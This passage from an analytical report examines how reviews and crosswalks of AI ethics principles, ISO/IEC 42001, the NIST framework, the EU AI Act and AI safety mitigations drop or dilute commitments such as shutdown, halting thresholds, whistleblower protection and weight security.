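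The reviewers were probably right that most of the documents contained little to record. Zeng and colleagues also found that most of their 27 documents did not cover AGI or superintelligence. Merging therefore loses material from only a few sources, especially Asilomar and the Charter, which contained much of what this literature had on the subject.

### A longer list with the details left in

Ryan and Stahl, in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, took the opposite approach. They used the 11 principles of Jobin and colleagues and 91 documents, most from the same collection, but wrote out what developers and users should do under each principle. They usually kept similar ideas separate when the documents did. Their guidelines have 61 sub-headings and a source beside nearly every requirement.

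Much of the detail concerns safety, and some of it is in unexpected places:

- An organisation has to terminate a system that is no longer under human control. This is under "remedy", a part of justice and fairness.
- People need to be able to interrupt a system or shut it down when it could cause harm. This is under "precaution", a part of non-maleficence.
- AI organisations should tell governments how likely they are to reach particular milestones. This is under "communication", a part of transparency.
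- Staff who discover errors, security breaches or data leaks have to report them to the relevant authorities. This is under "acting with integrity", a part of responsibility.
- Whistleblowers need protection, which appears under both justice and non-maleficence.

The source documents include a duty to switch off an uncontrollable system, but the short lists don't show it. A person who saw only the heading "justice and fairness" would be unlikely to look for that duty there.

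Even this careful merge left out race avoidance, capability caution and the controls on self-improving systems. Ryan and Stahl excluded guidance for policymakers, but that does not explain these gaps, since developers are the people who would race or build such systems. The merge also turned the Asilomar principle on superintelligence into a requirement to develop *AI* for the common good. The original principle limits when anyone may build superintelligence, whereas the new requirement is so general that the maker of a photo filter could meet it.

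In another case, the condition for halting development changed. Ryan and Stahl cite the European Commission's expert group on AI for the requirement that development should not go ahead in its current form if advisers cannot reach a consensus. The expert group's guidelines call for a halt if nobody can identify an ethically acceptable trade-off, and the halt also covers deployment and use. A team could easily agree on an unacceptable trade-off, and under the reworded version it could then proceed.

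Merging also made the principles more uniform in how binding they were. Ryan and Stahl note that the documents range from strict "must do" principles to "if possible" recommendations, but phrase most of their own results as things organisations "should" do.

They also acknowledge that so much detail has a drawback, because documents that are "long, wordy and difficult to digest" are unlikely to have much practical effect. Theirs takes up 26 journal pages. They also had not checked whether all the requirements were consistent with one another.

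### What the older documents never contained

Ryan and Stahl kept so much that their review helps show which items on the safety checklist were available to merge. The middle column below draws on their requirements, the other reviews and the Asilomar text. The last column gives the usual result in the reviews with short lists.

| Checklist item | In the older documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests for dangerous capabilities | Testing in general | Absent from the sources |
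| 2. Thresholds set in advance | "Red lines" that trigger an override or termination | Absorbed |
| 3. Halt when safeguards fall short | A halt when there is no acceptable trade-off | Absorbed |
| 4. Protection of model weights | Cybersecurity in general | Absent from the sources |
| 5. Intervention and shutdown | Interruption, shutdown and termination | Absorbed |
| 6. Unintended goals | Value alignment | Absorbed |
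| 7. Misuse for weapons and cyberattack | Warnings about military use and malicious hacking | Absorbed |
| 8. Limits on self-improving AI | Asilomar principle 22 | Absorbed or dropped |
| 9. Independent evaluation | External audits | Absorbed |
| 10. Incident reports | Reports of errors, breaches and leaks | Absorbed |
| 11. Whistleblower protection | Stated plainly in a few documents | A separate issue in Hagendorff's list, absorbed elsewhere |
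| 12. Restraint in racing | Asilomar principle 5 and OpenAI's Charter | Absorbed or dropped |

The two absences are provisional, because a document could contain a commitment that no reviewer reported. They are plausible, though, because Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting documents in April 2019, five years before the Seoul commitments, when few people thought a hostile government might steal a model's weights.

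A longer list of principles can keep a rare commitment visible. Hagendorff found whistleblower protection in only three of 22 documents but gave it its own row, so readers can see that it exists and is uncommon. Jobin and colleagues mention it as a means to transparency and as a part of responsibility, but it does not appear in their table of principles and codes.

### A review of the reviews

Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, merged the merges. They compared ten reviews, including all six above, to find the principles on which the reviews agree, and selected what they describe as the seven most frequent. Their text in fact names eight:

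- human control and autonomy
- safety, security and non-maleficence
- privacy
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and justice
- humanity, beneficence and sustainability
- accountability and explicability
- responsibility

They then compared these with the seven requirements for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group. Only responsibility had no counterpart, and they adopted the expert group's list.

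Advanced AI drops out as a topic at this stage. In the table by Papademas and colleagues, only one of the ten reviews, by Zeng and colleagues, includes it, so it is not among the most frequent topics.

Counting how many reviews list a principle also magnifies the choices each reviewer made. For Hagendorff, the table lists only accountability, privacy and fairness, the three principles he singled out as minimal requirements. It omits safety and cybersecurity, which he found in 16 of 22 documents. Another of the ten reviews covered only four principles chosen in advance (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency), so it could not have found agreement on safety even if all 47 of its documents included it.

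The ten reviews are also not independent. Several cover the same well-known documents, and Corrêa and colleagues took part of their collection from an inventory that Zeng and colleagues had started. Later reviews also reuse headings from earlier ones. According to Papademas and colleagues, a 2024 review of 93 studies on AI auditing found eight principles, then added sustainability, dignity and solidarity for completeness, although none of the studies explicitly mentioned them. These are the three rarest principles on Jobin and colleagues' list. A principle that had a heading in 2019 could therefore stay in the literature without new support, whereas somebody had to rediscover any that lacked one.

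Papademas and colleagues use the seven requirements to score how trustworthy an AI system is. They build a network based on the requirements, then apply PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, and a variant called TrustRank. The score can look precise, but it covers a system's ability to improve itself only if someone has placed that question under a heading like "technical robustness and safety".

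### Rare ethics commitments and missing regions

Merging also affected subjects other than safety. Truthfulness, children's rights and intellectual property are among the rarest principles in Corrêa and colleagues' list, and none of them has a heading in the reviews by Zeng, Jobin or Hagendorff and their colleagues. Corrêa and colleagues added truthfulness and children's rights only after they had begun reading, because the principles they took from earlier work did not cover them. If they had kept to the original list, they would probably have counted a commitment not to deceive people as transparency.

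Jobin and colleagues found solidarity in six of 84 documents, mostly in connection with job losses. Corrêa and colleagues had it on their starting list, but it is not among their final 17 principles.

Hagendorff suggests that accountability, privacy and fairness are so common partly because engineers already have technical fixes for them, or can develop them. Corrêa and colleagues similarly suspect that organisations prefer to express concern about problems they have some idea how to solve. If so, the ranking partly reflects how solvable a problem looked at the time, which would have lowered the rank of both truthfulness and the control of superintelligence.

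The ranking also depends on whose documents the reviewers could find and read. Hagendorff excluded documents not in English. Jobin and colleagues think their search may have favoured English results. The United States and the United Kingdom account for 34 of their 84 documents, and their table lists no issuer from China, Africa or South America, apart from international bodies. Corrêa and colleagues searched in more languages (they give the number as both six and four, and name five). But 58 of their 200 documents came from the United States, 11 from China and one from India. Nearly two thirds of the 200 date from 2017 to 2019.

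Corrêa and colleagues point to research and legislation in Africa that did not take the form they were looking for, so they do not conclude that the missing countries have no interest in AI ethics. The imbalance may affect safety too. The only review with a heading for superintelligence came from Zeng and colleagues in Beijing, who also proposed that principles should consider how people and future AI might live together "harmoniously".

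### Agreement on words

The reviewers warned against reading too much into their counts. Jobin and colleagues found five principles in more than half of their documents, but the documents differ on what each principle means, why it matters, whom it applies to and how to put it into practice. For instance, responsibility falls on developers in some documents and on institutions or the whole industry in others, and the documents also differ on whether to hold an AI system itself accountable. In a report for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena (2020) again contrasted the apparent agreement that AI should be "ethical" with the continuing debate about what that means.

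Corrêa and colleagues compared two definitions of transparency. Both call for explanations that people can understand, but only one mentions audits. A company could satisfy the other by explaining its system to every customer while refusing outside audits. Only the definition that mentions audits covers independent evaluation, which is on the safety checklist.

Non-maleficence has the same problem on a larger scale. Jobin and colleagues found it in 60 of 84 documents, but that doesn't show wide agreement on preventing catastrophes, because most of the documents that specify a harm mean discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. Some documents require developers to avoid harm regardless of the benefits, while others let them weigh the risks against the benefits. A developer with a dangerous but profitable model would have to withhold it under the first rule and might be free to release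 it under the second, yet both rules count as support for the same principle.

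## Crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act

The reviews of AI principles mostly describe what the documents have in common. A crosswalk between ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act has more direct consequences, because a company uses it to decide what its staff will do and what it will show an auditor.

The merge by Butt and colleagues for transport systems is worth examining closely because they published their rules, their software and an account of what they had not tested. It covers AI in vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud, which different organisations usually run. Their example is a smart intersection that fails to detect a pedestrian. The vehicle manufacturer blames the roadside data, the roadside vendor blames a model update from the cloud, and the cloud operator blames the roadside configuration. Each can show that it complied with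 its own reading of one framework, but nobody has the complete record.

### Five phases and three tests

Butt and colleagues worked in five phases:

1. *Extraction.* They split the texts into items that someone could assess separately. ISO/IEC 42001 supplied 55 items, the AI Act 37 and NIST's framework 62, which makes 154.
2. *Coding.* They labelled each item with one of eight domains, such as risk management or human oversight. They also recorded the type of duty, the evidence it needs, the role responsible, the part of the transport system and the stage of the system's life.
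3. *Matching.* They compared items that might overlap, using three tests.
4. *Drafting.* They wrote one control for each group of matching items, gave precedence to the strictest version and recorded their reasons.
5. *Evidence.* They assigned documents to each control. Twenty documents replace the 37 that, by their own estimate, a company would write if it handled the three texts separately.

In the *intent test*, they checked whether two items require the same action on the same object. The objects come from a fixed list that covers the risk register, datasets, oversight mechanisms, documentation, suppliers and incidents. In the *evidence test*, they checked whether one document would satisfy an assessor on both items. In the *strictness test*, they used the partial order from the section on drafting to check whether one item is stricter than the other.

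| Intent test | Evidence test | Strictness test | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same object, same action | One document is enough | Equally strict | One control, one document |
| Same object, same action | One document is enough | One is stricter | One control with the stricter objective, and a link to the weaker item |
| Same object, same action | Separate documents needed | Any result | One control, several documents |
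| Same object, same action | Any result | Neither is stricter | One control that combines both |
| Same object, different action | – | – | No merge, but a link to the nearest control |
| Only an outside body can act | – | – | Excluded at the start |

These rules are much safer than a similarity score because they never merge two items about different objects, however alike the wording. But the list of objects is fixed, and a decision to halt development doesn't clearly match any of them, so a coder has to file it under something else or leave it out.

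When drafting the risk assessment control, Butt and colleagues gave precedence to the AI Act because it requires continuous risk management throughout a system's life, while ISO/IEC 42001 works in review cycles and NIST's guidance is voluntary. Their decision record contains this reasoning, but the control's published objective is only to identify and evaluate risks, including those to safety, and omits the word "continuous". Someone who reads the catalogue without the decision records therefore gets a weaker control than a merge that keeps the strictest rule should produce.

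### The data-quality example

Butt and colleagues traced one group of items through all five phases. The group starts with twelve items: four from ISO/IEC 42001, the first five paragraphs of the AI Act's Article 10, and the NIST subcategories MAP 2.1 to 2.3. They report that all twelve concern the same object, the dataset.

The intent test then splits the group into two controls, one for data quality and one for bias, because checking that data are complete and representative is a different action from looking for unfair bias. The data quality control takes its objective from Article 10, which prescribes what good practice involves, while the ISO text requires data management in general terms. Article 10(5) stays outside the merge because it lets companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias under certain conditions, and neither of the other texts has a comparable provision.

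So far the rules work well, and they keep bias distinct from data quality. The example is also better than most crosswalks at showing who is responsible for what. Roadside sensors generate the data, so the company that runs them produces the data quality report, but the transport authority is legally accountable for it. Butt and colleagues record both roles and require a contract to connect them. They also note that legal responsibility can shift. Under Article 25, an authority that retrains a supplied model on local traffic data can become the system's legal provider, even if the equipment has not changed.

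The NIST items are less convincing. MAP 2.1 covers defining the tasks a system will support, and MAP 2.2 covers documenting its knowledge limits and how people will oversee its output. Neither mentions a dataset. Both are in the original group of twelve, but neither is among the data-quality control's published references. Those references instead include MEASURE 2.6, which covers demonstrating that a system is safe and was not in the group.

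A company could have excellent training data and never demonstrate that its system is safe. MEASURE 2.6 also appears under the control on robustness and security, which aims to test resilience to disturbances, adversarial inputs and cyberattacks. This control is closer to safety, but a system can resist attack and still be unsafe. Both controls link back to NIST, so a careful reader could recover the commitment to demonstrate safety, but the text of the controls at best absorbs it into other requirements.

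### Where the reduction happened

The next table shows how many items each domain received and how many controls came out.

| Domain | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act | NIST | Total | Controls | Items per control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 23 | 6 | 24 | 53 | 2 | 26.5 |
| Data governance | 5 | 7 | 5 | 17 | 2 | 8.5 |
| Human oversight | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Transparency | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
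| Accuracy and robustness | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Documentation | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Supply chain | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Incident management | 7 | 2 | 11 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| All | 55 | 37 | 62 | 154 | 12 | 12.8 |

Risk management contains about a third of all the items but has only two controls, one for assessing risks and one for treating them. Butt and colleagues attribute this to a deep overlap between the three texts. Much of what they merged is probably repetition, since each text describes the same cycle of finding, rating and reducing risks in several steps. But the domain also includes anything about risk that doesn't fit better elsewhere, such as rules on how much risk is acceptable.

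They measure reduction as 1 minus the number of controls divided by the number of items. This gives 96 per cent for risk management and 87 per cent for human oversight, the lowest figure among domains with more than one control. They attribute the lower figure to the AI Act's detailed rules on intervention, which the merge preserved. But human oversight (15 items), accuracy and robustness (16 items) and data governance (17 items) were each reduced to two controls, and the latter two domains both scored about 88 per cent. Human oversight scored lower because it started with fewer items, so the figure doesn't measure how much detail survived.

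### What 91.7 per cent coverage includes

Butt and colleagues report that their controls cover 91.7 per cent of the source items in a full deployment, with AI in vehicles, at the roadside and in the cloud, and that all 154 items resolve to at least one control. These statements can't both be true in the ordinary sense, because all twelve controls are active in a full deployment, so coverage would be 100 per cent.

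The percentages for the separate sources correspond to 52 of 55 ISO items, 34 of 37 from the AI Act and 55 of 62 from NIST. That makes 141 items, which is also the number of links that their software verified for a full deployment. The likeliest explanation is that all 154 items have a domain but only 141 have a control. (The figure of 91.7 per cent is the average of the three percentages; 141 out of 154 is 91.6 per cent.)

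The starting inventory had more than 154 items. Butt and colleagues removed eight of about 45 AI Act items. These eight covered conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the law before sale), market surveillance (regulators' checks after sale) and CE marking (the mark that declares compliance). They also removed ten of NIST's 72 subcategories, those on organisational profiling and stakeholder engagement. Restoring these 18 items lowers coverage to 82 per cent.

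| Source | Items with a control | Share of items extracted | Share of the starting inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 52 | 94.5% of 55 | 94.5% of 55 |
| AI Act | 34 | 91.9% of 37 | 75.6% of 45 |
| NIST | 55 | 88.7% of 62 | 76.4% of 72 |
| All three | 141 | 91.6% of 154 | 82.0% of 172 |

The exclusions are reasonable for a list addressed to engineers, who do not run a regulator's inspections. The 13 items without a control concern internal audit, management review, conformity assessment, registration, marking, organisational profiling and stakeholder engagement. Most of the excluded items, counting the 18 removed at the start, involve someone outside the engineering team checking the work or having a say in it. A company that treated the twelve controls as its only duties would lose much of that outside scrutiny.

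It is also unclear which ten NIST items they removed. They name the categories GOVERN 1 and GOVERN 2 as well as stakeholder engagement. GOVERN 1 has seven subcategories and GOVERN 2 has three, which already makes ten and leaves none for stakeholder engagement, yet the documentation control still cites GOVERN 1.3 to 1.5. They describe the excluded items as setting the context for governance, which doesn't fit GOVERN 1.7, on phasing out systems safely, or GOVERN 2.3, which makes executives responsible for decisions about risk.

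Even the figure of 82 per cent is too high, because the inventory of 45 contains only duties for high-risk systems and leaves out the practices that the Act bans outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, lists nine, including social scoring and real-time biometric identification for law enforcement in public places. The second is relevant to roadside cameras. A company could therefore have all twelve controls in place for a system whose use the Act bans.

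Coverage does not depend on how much an organisation does. In the software, a rural intersection with two AI components and no AI in the cloud or in vehicles still scores 88.1 per cent for coverage. Butt and colleagues wrote all four test scenarios themselves, and they state that the results do not show whether a company would pass an audit. They also acknowledge that the measure gives a legal duty the same weight as a voluntary suggestion.

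### Eight, twelve or thirty-six controls

Butt and colleagues tested whether the number of controls made a difference by regrouping the same 154 items in two other ways. Dropping the requirement that merged items share an action produced eight controls, one for each domain. Allowing merges only within a single source produced 36.

| | 8 controls | 12 controls | 36 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the number of items | 94.8% | 92.2% | 76.6% |
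| Controls that draw on all three sources | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Distinct patterns of where controls apply | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The version with 36 controls was bound to fail the second measure, since none of its controls could draw on more than one source. Comparing the versions with eight and twelve controls is more informative. The twelve-control version did not score better on any structural measure, and the eight-control version did better on the reduction figure. Butt and colleagues report this but defend twelve controls, mainly because that version separates activities that happen at different stages of a system's life.

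The eight-control version merges the design of human oversight with the ability to override and interrupt a system. A company could then cite well-trained operators and clear displays as evidence of human oversight without having built a way to stop the system. This is a serious loss for safety, and it did not show up in the measures.

Suppose, as a more extreme case, that somebody merged all 154 items into a single control, "govern AI responsibly". The reduction would rise to 99.4 per cent, the control would draw on all three sources, and every item could still have a working link to it. Only the number of patterns would show the loss, because a single control can apply in only one pattern of places. A compliance team that compares products by coverage, reduction and traceability may therefore choose the one that has lost the most.

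### References to clauses that do not exist

ISO/IEC 42001 has an annex of 38 controls in nine areas, numbered A.2 to A.10. The catalogue by Butt and colleagues cites areas up to A.18. The next table compares the catalogue's references with the standard's headings.

| Control in the catalogue | ISO area cited | What the standard has there |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight design | A.15 | Nothing |
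| Override and intervention | A.15 | Nothing |
| Transparency | A.13 and A.14 | Nothing; information for interested parties is in A.8 |
| Documentation | A.12 | Nothing |
| Supplier assessment | A.18 | Nothing; suppliers are in A.10 |
| Incident response | A.16 and A.17 | Nothing; communication of incidents is in A.8 |
| Accuracy validation | A.9 | Responsible use of AI systems |
| Robustness and security | A.10 | Suppliers, customers and the division of responsibilities |

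Six of the twelve controls cite ISO/IEC 42001 areas that do not exist. Three of these (override, transparency and supplier assessment) have no other ISO reference. Some of the errors may only be wrong labels on items that Butt and colleagues read correctly. The human oversight error is more serious, because they reason from the contents of A.15, which is not in the standard. They write that A.15 requires documented treatment of oversight, that neither it nor Article 14 is stricter, and that the control therefore combines the two.

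Their software checked every link from an item to a control and from there to a document, and found none that were broken. An item labelled "A.15.3" passes this check as long as the database contains an entry with that label, even if the standard does not. Butt and colleagues warn that a clean result confirms only that the catalogue is internally consistent. An auditor who looked up the clause in the standard would quickly find the mistake.

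No second coder has tested the mapping either. Butt and colleagues plan a study in which two practitioners will independently code 30 items, ten from each source. They will measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agreed on 24 of the 30 items and guessing would have produced 6 agreements, kappa would be (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.75, just above the target of 0.70. The study would be an improvement, but it covers only the labels for domain, type of duty and place in the transport system. Commitments can be lost later, when someone judges that two items require the same thing. A second reader should check those judgments too, preferably with the original texts open.

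### NIST's published crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001

A crosswalk can cover every provision and still hide a gap. NIST lists Microsoft as the provider of the crosswalk between its framework and ISO/IEC 42001. NIST staff review submissions before posting them, but the listing rules require accuracy only about NIST's own framework. The table NIST hosts is based on the final draft of the ISO standard. It pairs each of NIST's 72 subcategories with at least one ISO provision and includes all 38 ISO controls, so coverage by the usual measure is 100 per cent in both directions.

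The table has no column for the type of match, though, and several rows pair items that look only distantly related.

| NIST subcategory | ISO provisions in the same row |
|---|---|
| MANAGE 2.4: deactivating systems that depart from their intended use | Intended use, information for users, technical documentation, design and development processes |
| GOVERN 1.7: phasing out systems safely | Operation and monitoring |
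| MAP 1.5: deciding how much risk to tolerate | The general clause on risks and opportunities |
| MEASURE 2.7: evaluating security and resilience | Data for development, roles, alignment with other policies and four more, none with "security" in its title |
| MANAGE 2.2: sustaining the value of deployed systems | Reporting of concerns and seven others |

None of the provisions listed beside MANAGE 2.4 has a title about deactivation. Their text may touch on it, but a company with good technical documentation could use this row to claim it had covered deactivation. "Reporting of concerns" is the ISO control whose title comes closest to whistleblower protection, item 11 on the safety checklist. It appears only once, in the row about sustaining the value of AI systems, where few people would look for it.

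Three crosswalks list an equivalent for human oversight in ISO/IEC 42001. Butt and colleagues cite an area that does not exist. Microsoft's table pairs NIST's subcategory on oversight with design processes, technical documentation and information for users. Dhiman's comparison lists "Annex A oversight controls" without a number, although none of the 38 controls has "oversight" in its title. The standard may well deal with oversight under other headings, but the most accurate entry would probably have been "partial" or "no direct equivalent", and having a cell to fill encourages people to find a match.

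### Whose risk counts

Butt and colleagues merged the most in risk management, where European officials see a basic difference between the sources. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, explains that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI. The AI Act instead protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

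A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants risks lending to people who won't repay and wrongly refusing people who would. If the bank assesses risks to its own objectives, bad loans rank first, and wrongful refusals matter mainly because they can lead to complaints and lawsuits. Under the AI Act, wrongful refusals are the main concern. Both assessments produce a risk register, so they easily pass the intent test as the same action on the same object. The merged control to identify and evaluate "AI-specific risks" does not specify whether these are risks to the organization or to the people its AI affects.

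The contrast is one of emphasis, since ISO/IEC 42001 does have four controls on assessing the impact of AI systems, including impacts on individuals and society. A certified company should therefore have thought about the applicants. The JRC also accepts that parts of the standard could be useful in European standards. But it describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, which is hard to reconcile with the deep overlap Butt and colleagues found.

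Dhiman goes further and argues that better wording cannot remove the three differences that most crosswalks neglect.

| | AI Act | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Law | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard with certification |
| What it governs | An AI system, and the companies that supply or use it | Risk management over a system's life | An organisation's management system |
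| How it identifies risk | Mainly by whether the intended purpose is on a list | By measurement in context | By the organisation's own assessment, plus an impact assessment |

Dhiman responds with a taxonomy that keeps the answers separate. It groups the controls into eight domains, much like those of Butt and colleagues, and has five layers for comparing the texts: purpose, what the text governs, how it treats risk, which controls it requires and what counts as evidence. Each control links back to its sources and forward to the evidence, and each AI system has three recorded risk verdicts instead of one.

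Dhiman gives the example of a system that sorts medical scans so that radiologists see urgent cases first. The AI Act classes it as high-risk, regardless of what the hospital measures. A careful evaluation under the NIST framework might find little remaining risk, because a radiologist still makes each decision. If the hospital averaged the two ratings into "medium", it could miss a legal duty. If it keeps both, staff can see that the system works well and that the law still applies in full.

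This is a better design than a single merged risk rating, and it takes little extra work. Dhiman acknowledges that its benefits are still untested, because the taxonomy rests on document analysis and worked examples. The layers preserve how binding a commitment is and who must act on it, but they don't prevent vague controls within a domain. An organisation could label a control "EU law, high-risk systems" and still leave out the threshold.

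A document's legal status can also change while its wording stays the same. Colorado's original AI law let companies use adherence to NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a legal defence, which gave two voluntary texts some legal weight. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A crosswalk that recorded only matching content would not have shown either change.

### General controls with the details stored separately

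In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, set out 42 controls that address about 50 risk scenarios and the requirements of various laws. The controls are deliberately general. The specific requirements of a law or risk go into a *configuration*, a list of tasks attached to the control for a particular use.

Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, which maps to a control on setting up and applying fairness tests. That control alone would weaken the law's requirement to calculate specifically whether a tool selects some groups less often than others. The configuration lists this calculation as a task, so a company that uses both the control and the configuration keeps the law's specific requirement.

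This resembles the common core with additions, and it has the same weak point. A company that exports the 42 controls to a spreadsheet without the configurations has only a list of headings. Eisenberg and colleagues also leave the choice of configuration largely to the person in charge of governance, and say that a system for constructing the right one in each context is beyond the scope of their work.

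They are stricter about laws than about risks. For a law, they look for the smallest set of controls that achieves compliance and the tasks each control needs. For a risk, they assume only that a linked control reduces it by more than a negligible amount, so a dangerous capability could have several controls linked to it and still be mostly uncontrolled. This matters for the safety checklist because several of its items appear in voluntary documents but not in the laws that companies usually load into such software.

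The only law used to validate the framework was the Colorado AI Act, which the state has since replaced. The mapping now needs to be redone, though this does not discredit the method.

### The AI Act's current timetable and its missing standards

The AI Act's dates have also changed. Butt and colleagues built their adoption plan around August 2026, when the high-risk duties were scheduled to apply, though they noted a proposal to delay them. That delay is now law, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable.

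| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, governance rules and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; transparency duties for some generative systems already on the market |
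| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and road traffic management |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |

The delay changes the compliance dates much more than the requirements. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". Most existing mappings of the high-risk articles should therefore still be usable once someone corrects the dates.

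The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. *Harmonised standards* are European standards written at the Commission's request to support a law. If a company follows one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, regulators presume that it complies with the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only harmonised standards carry this presumption. Neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor a crosswalk provides it, and Dhiman calls it a category error to treat the certificate as proof of compliance with the Act.

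The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The rest are still in development. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and it points companies to the code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

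European standards bodies could in principle have filled the gap by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 in full, but they wrote a new text on quality management because of the JRC's objections. The JRC wanted requirements that focus on products and on risks to people, with verifiable results. For human oversight, for instance, it expects standards to set criteria for testing whether the oversight works, so that a company could no longer rely on a document that merely describes it.

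Such standards would improve crosswalks only if the merged controls changed to reflect them. Butt and colleagues reviewed a draft standard on quality management under the Act and expected to need no new controls. Most of its requirements would become additional links under the documentation control, and more specific ones would become extensions. The twelve controls that staff read would stay the same, even if the new standard required much more.

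## Merging documents written about the safety of advanced AI

Most of the documents in the ethics reviews said little about advanced AI, so the reviewers had few commitments about it to lose. Documents devoted to safety are a better test of merging itself. Two recent merges of such documents are detailed enough to check: an MIT taxonomy of measures against AI risk and METR's list of what company safety policies have in common.

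### 831 measures under 23 headings

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures that reduce AI risk, which they call mitigations, from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. Several of these researchers had also worked on the AI Risk Repository. They placed 815 of the mitigations in 23 subcategories. The table shows ten of the subcategories, with the safety checklist items that best fit each one.

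| Subcategory | Mitigations | Documents (of 13) | Closest checklist items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 | 1, tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 | 2, thresholds |
| Model and infrastructure security | 32 | 11 | 4, protection of weights |
| Safety decision frameworks | 31 | 11 | 3, halting |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 11 | 10, incident reports |
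| Third-party system access | 19 | 7 | 9, independent evaluation |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 | 11, whistleblower protection |
| Model alignment | 9 | 5 | 6, unintended goals |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 5 | None directly |
| Conflict-of-interest protection | 8 | 3 | None directly |

Safety is much better represented here than in the ethics reviews. Protection of model weights, which the older documents apparently never mentioned, has its own heading, with a description that refers to theft. Whistleblowers also have a heading. Saeri and colleagues did not require a subject to appear in a minimum number of documents, so one found in only three could keep its own heading.

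As in the AI Risk Repository, the number of items on a subject is a poor guide to how many documents cover it. Data governance has 57 mitigations and whistleblower protection has 10, but each appears in seven documents. Long documents also account for much of the total. NIST's profile for generative AI and a British government paper supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations, while a Californian bill and a draft of the EU's code of practice together supplied 26.

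A promise to halt is less well preserved. The description of safety decision frameworks covers protocols and commitments that constrain decisions about developing, deploying and scaling up models. That includes a promise to halt, but also a committee that reviews each launch and never stops one, so someone working from the heading alone would not see the promise. The public database reduces this loss by keeping the original names and descriptions where possible. Limits on self-improving AI and restraint in racing have no heading, although the paper suggests competitive dynamics as a subject for future research.

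The choice of headings also affected which part of a commitment stayed visible. Saeri and colleagues tried grouping the mitigations by stage of risk management, by stage of a system's life, by who acts, by the risk addressed, and by whether the target was the technology or human behaviour. They combined the groupings by stage of a system's life and by target because that fit the most mitigations. Grouping by who acts would have shown who carries out each mitigation, which the final headings mostly do not.

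### Measures that fitted nowhere

Sixteen mitigations, from eight documents, did not fit any subcategory. They include "avoiding hype", testimony to policymakers and two items on safety culture. Saeri and colleagues explain that culture is a broad organisational condition, which is hard to turn into a discrete action. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a database of actions, but a rule can still require it. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, Measure 8.3 of the code requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture.

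Other exclusions are harder to defend. One excluded mitigation combined auditing, red teaming and staged release. Testing and staged deployment both have headings, but each mitigation could have only one heading, so this one was left out. Splitting it at extraction would have solved the problem. Another excluded mitigation was training a model so that modifying it for malicious use becomes too costly. This is a concrete safeguard against misuse (item 7) and seems to belong under model safety engineering.

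### "Risk management" and "red teaming"

All 13 documents discuss risk management, but they define it differently or not at all. The definitions usually cover finding, evaluating and reducing risks. Some also include the rules and culture that support this work, and others include monitoring after release. Saeri and colleagues cite a survey of AI experts in which 26 per cent answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice. They acknowledge that their risk management category overlaps with safety decision frameworks, risk disclosure and monitoring. A duty to set a threshold could therefore be listed among the 125 risk management items while the duty to act on that threshold is listed under another heading.

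Red teaming, in which people attack or probe a system to find its weaknesses, has a similar problem. It can cover many methods and kinds of threat, and there is little agreement about who should do it. A company could satisfy a merged requirement to "conduct red teaming" by asking its own staff to spend an afternoon trying to make a chatbot say something rude, or by paying outside biologists to spend months testing whether it helps someone make a pathogen.

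Saeri and colleagues also tried extracting the mitigations with language models, and compared the results with a person's extraction from the same documents. The models sometimes invented mitigations, combined separate ones or missed them, so people did the extraction. An invented mitigation would look like a commitment from the sources, and two separate mitigations could be merged without anyone approving the match. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, because a person reviewed every suggestion.

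### What twelve company policies share

None of the 13 documents is a company's own safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated on 9 December 2025, compares twelve such policies.

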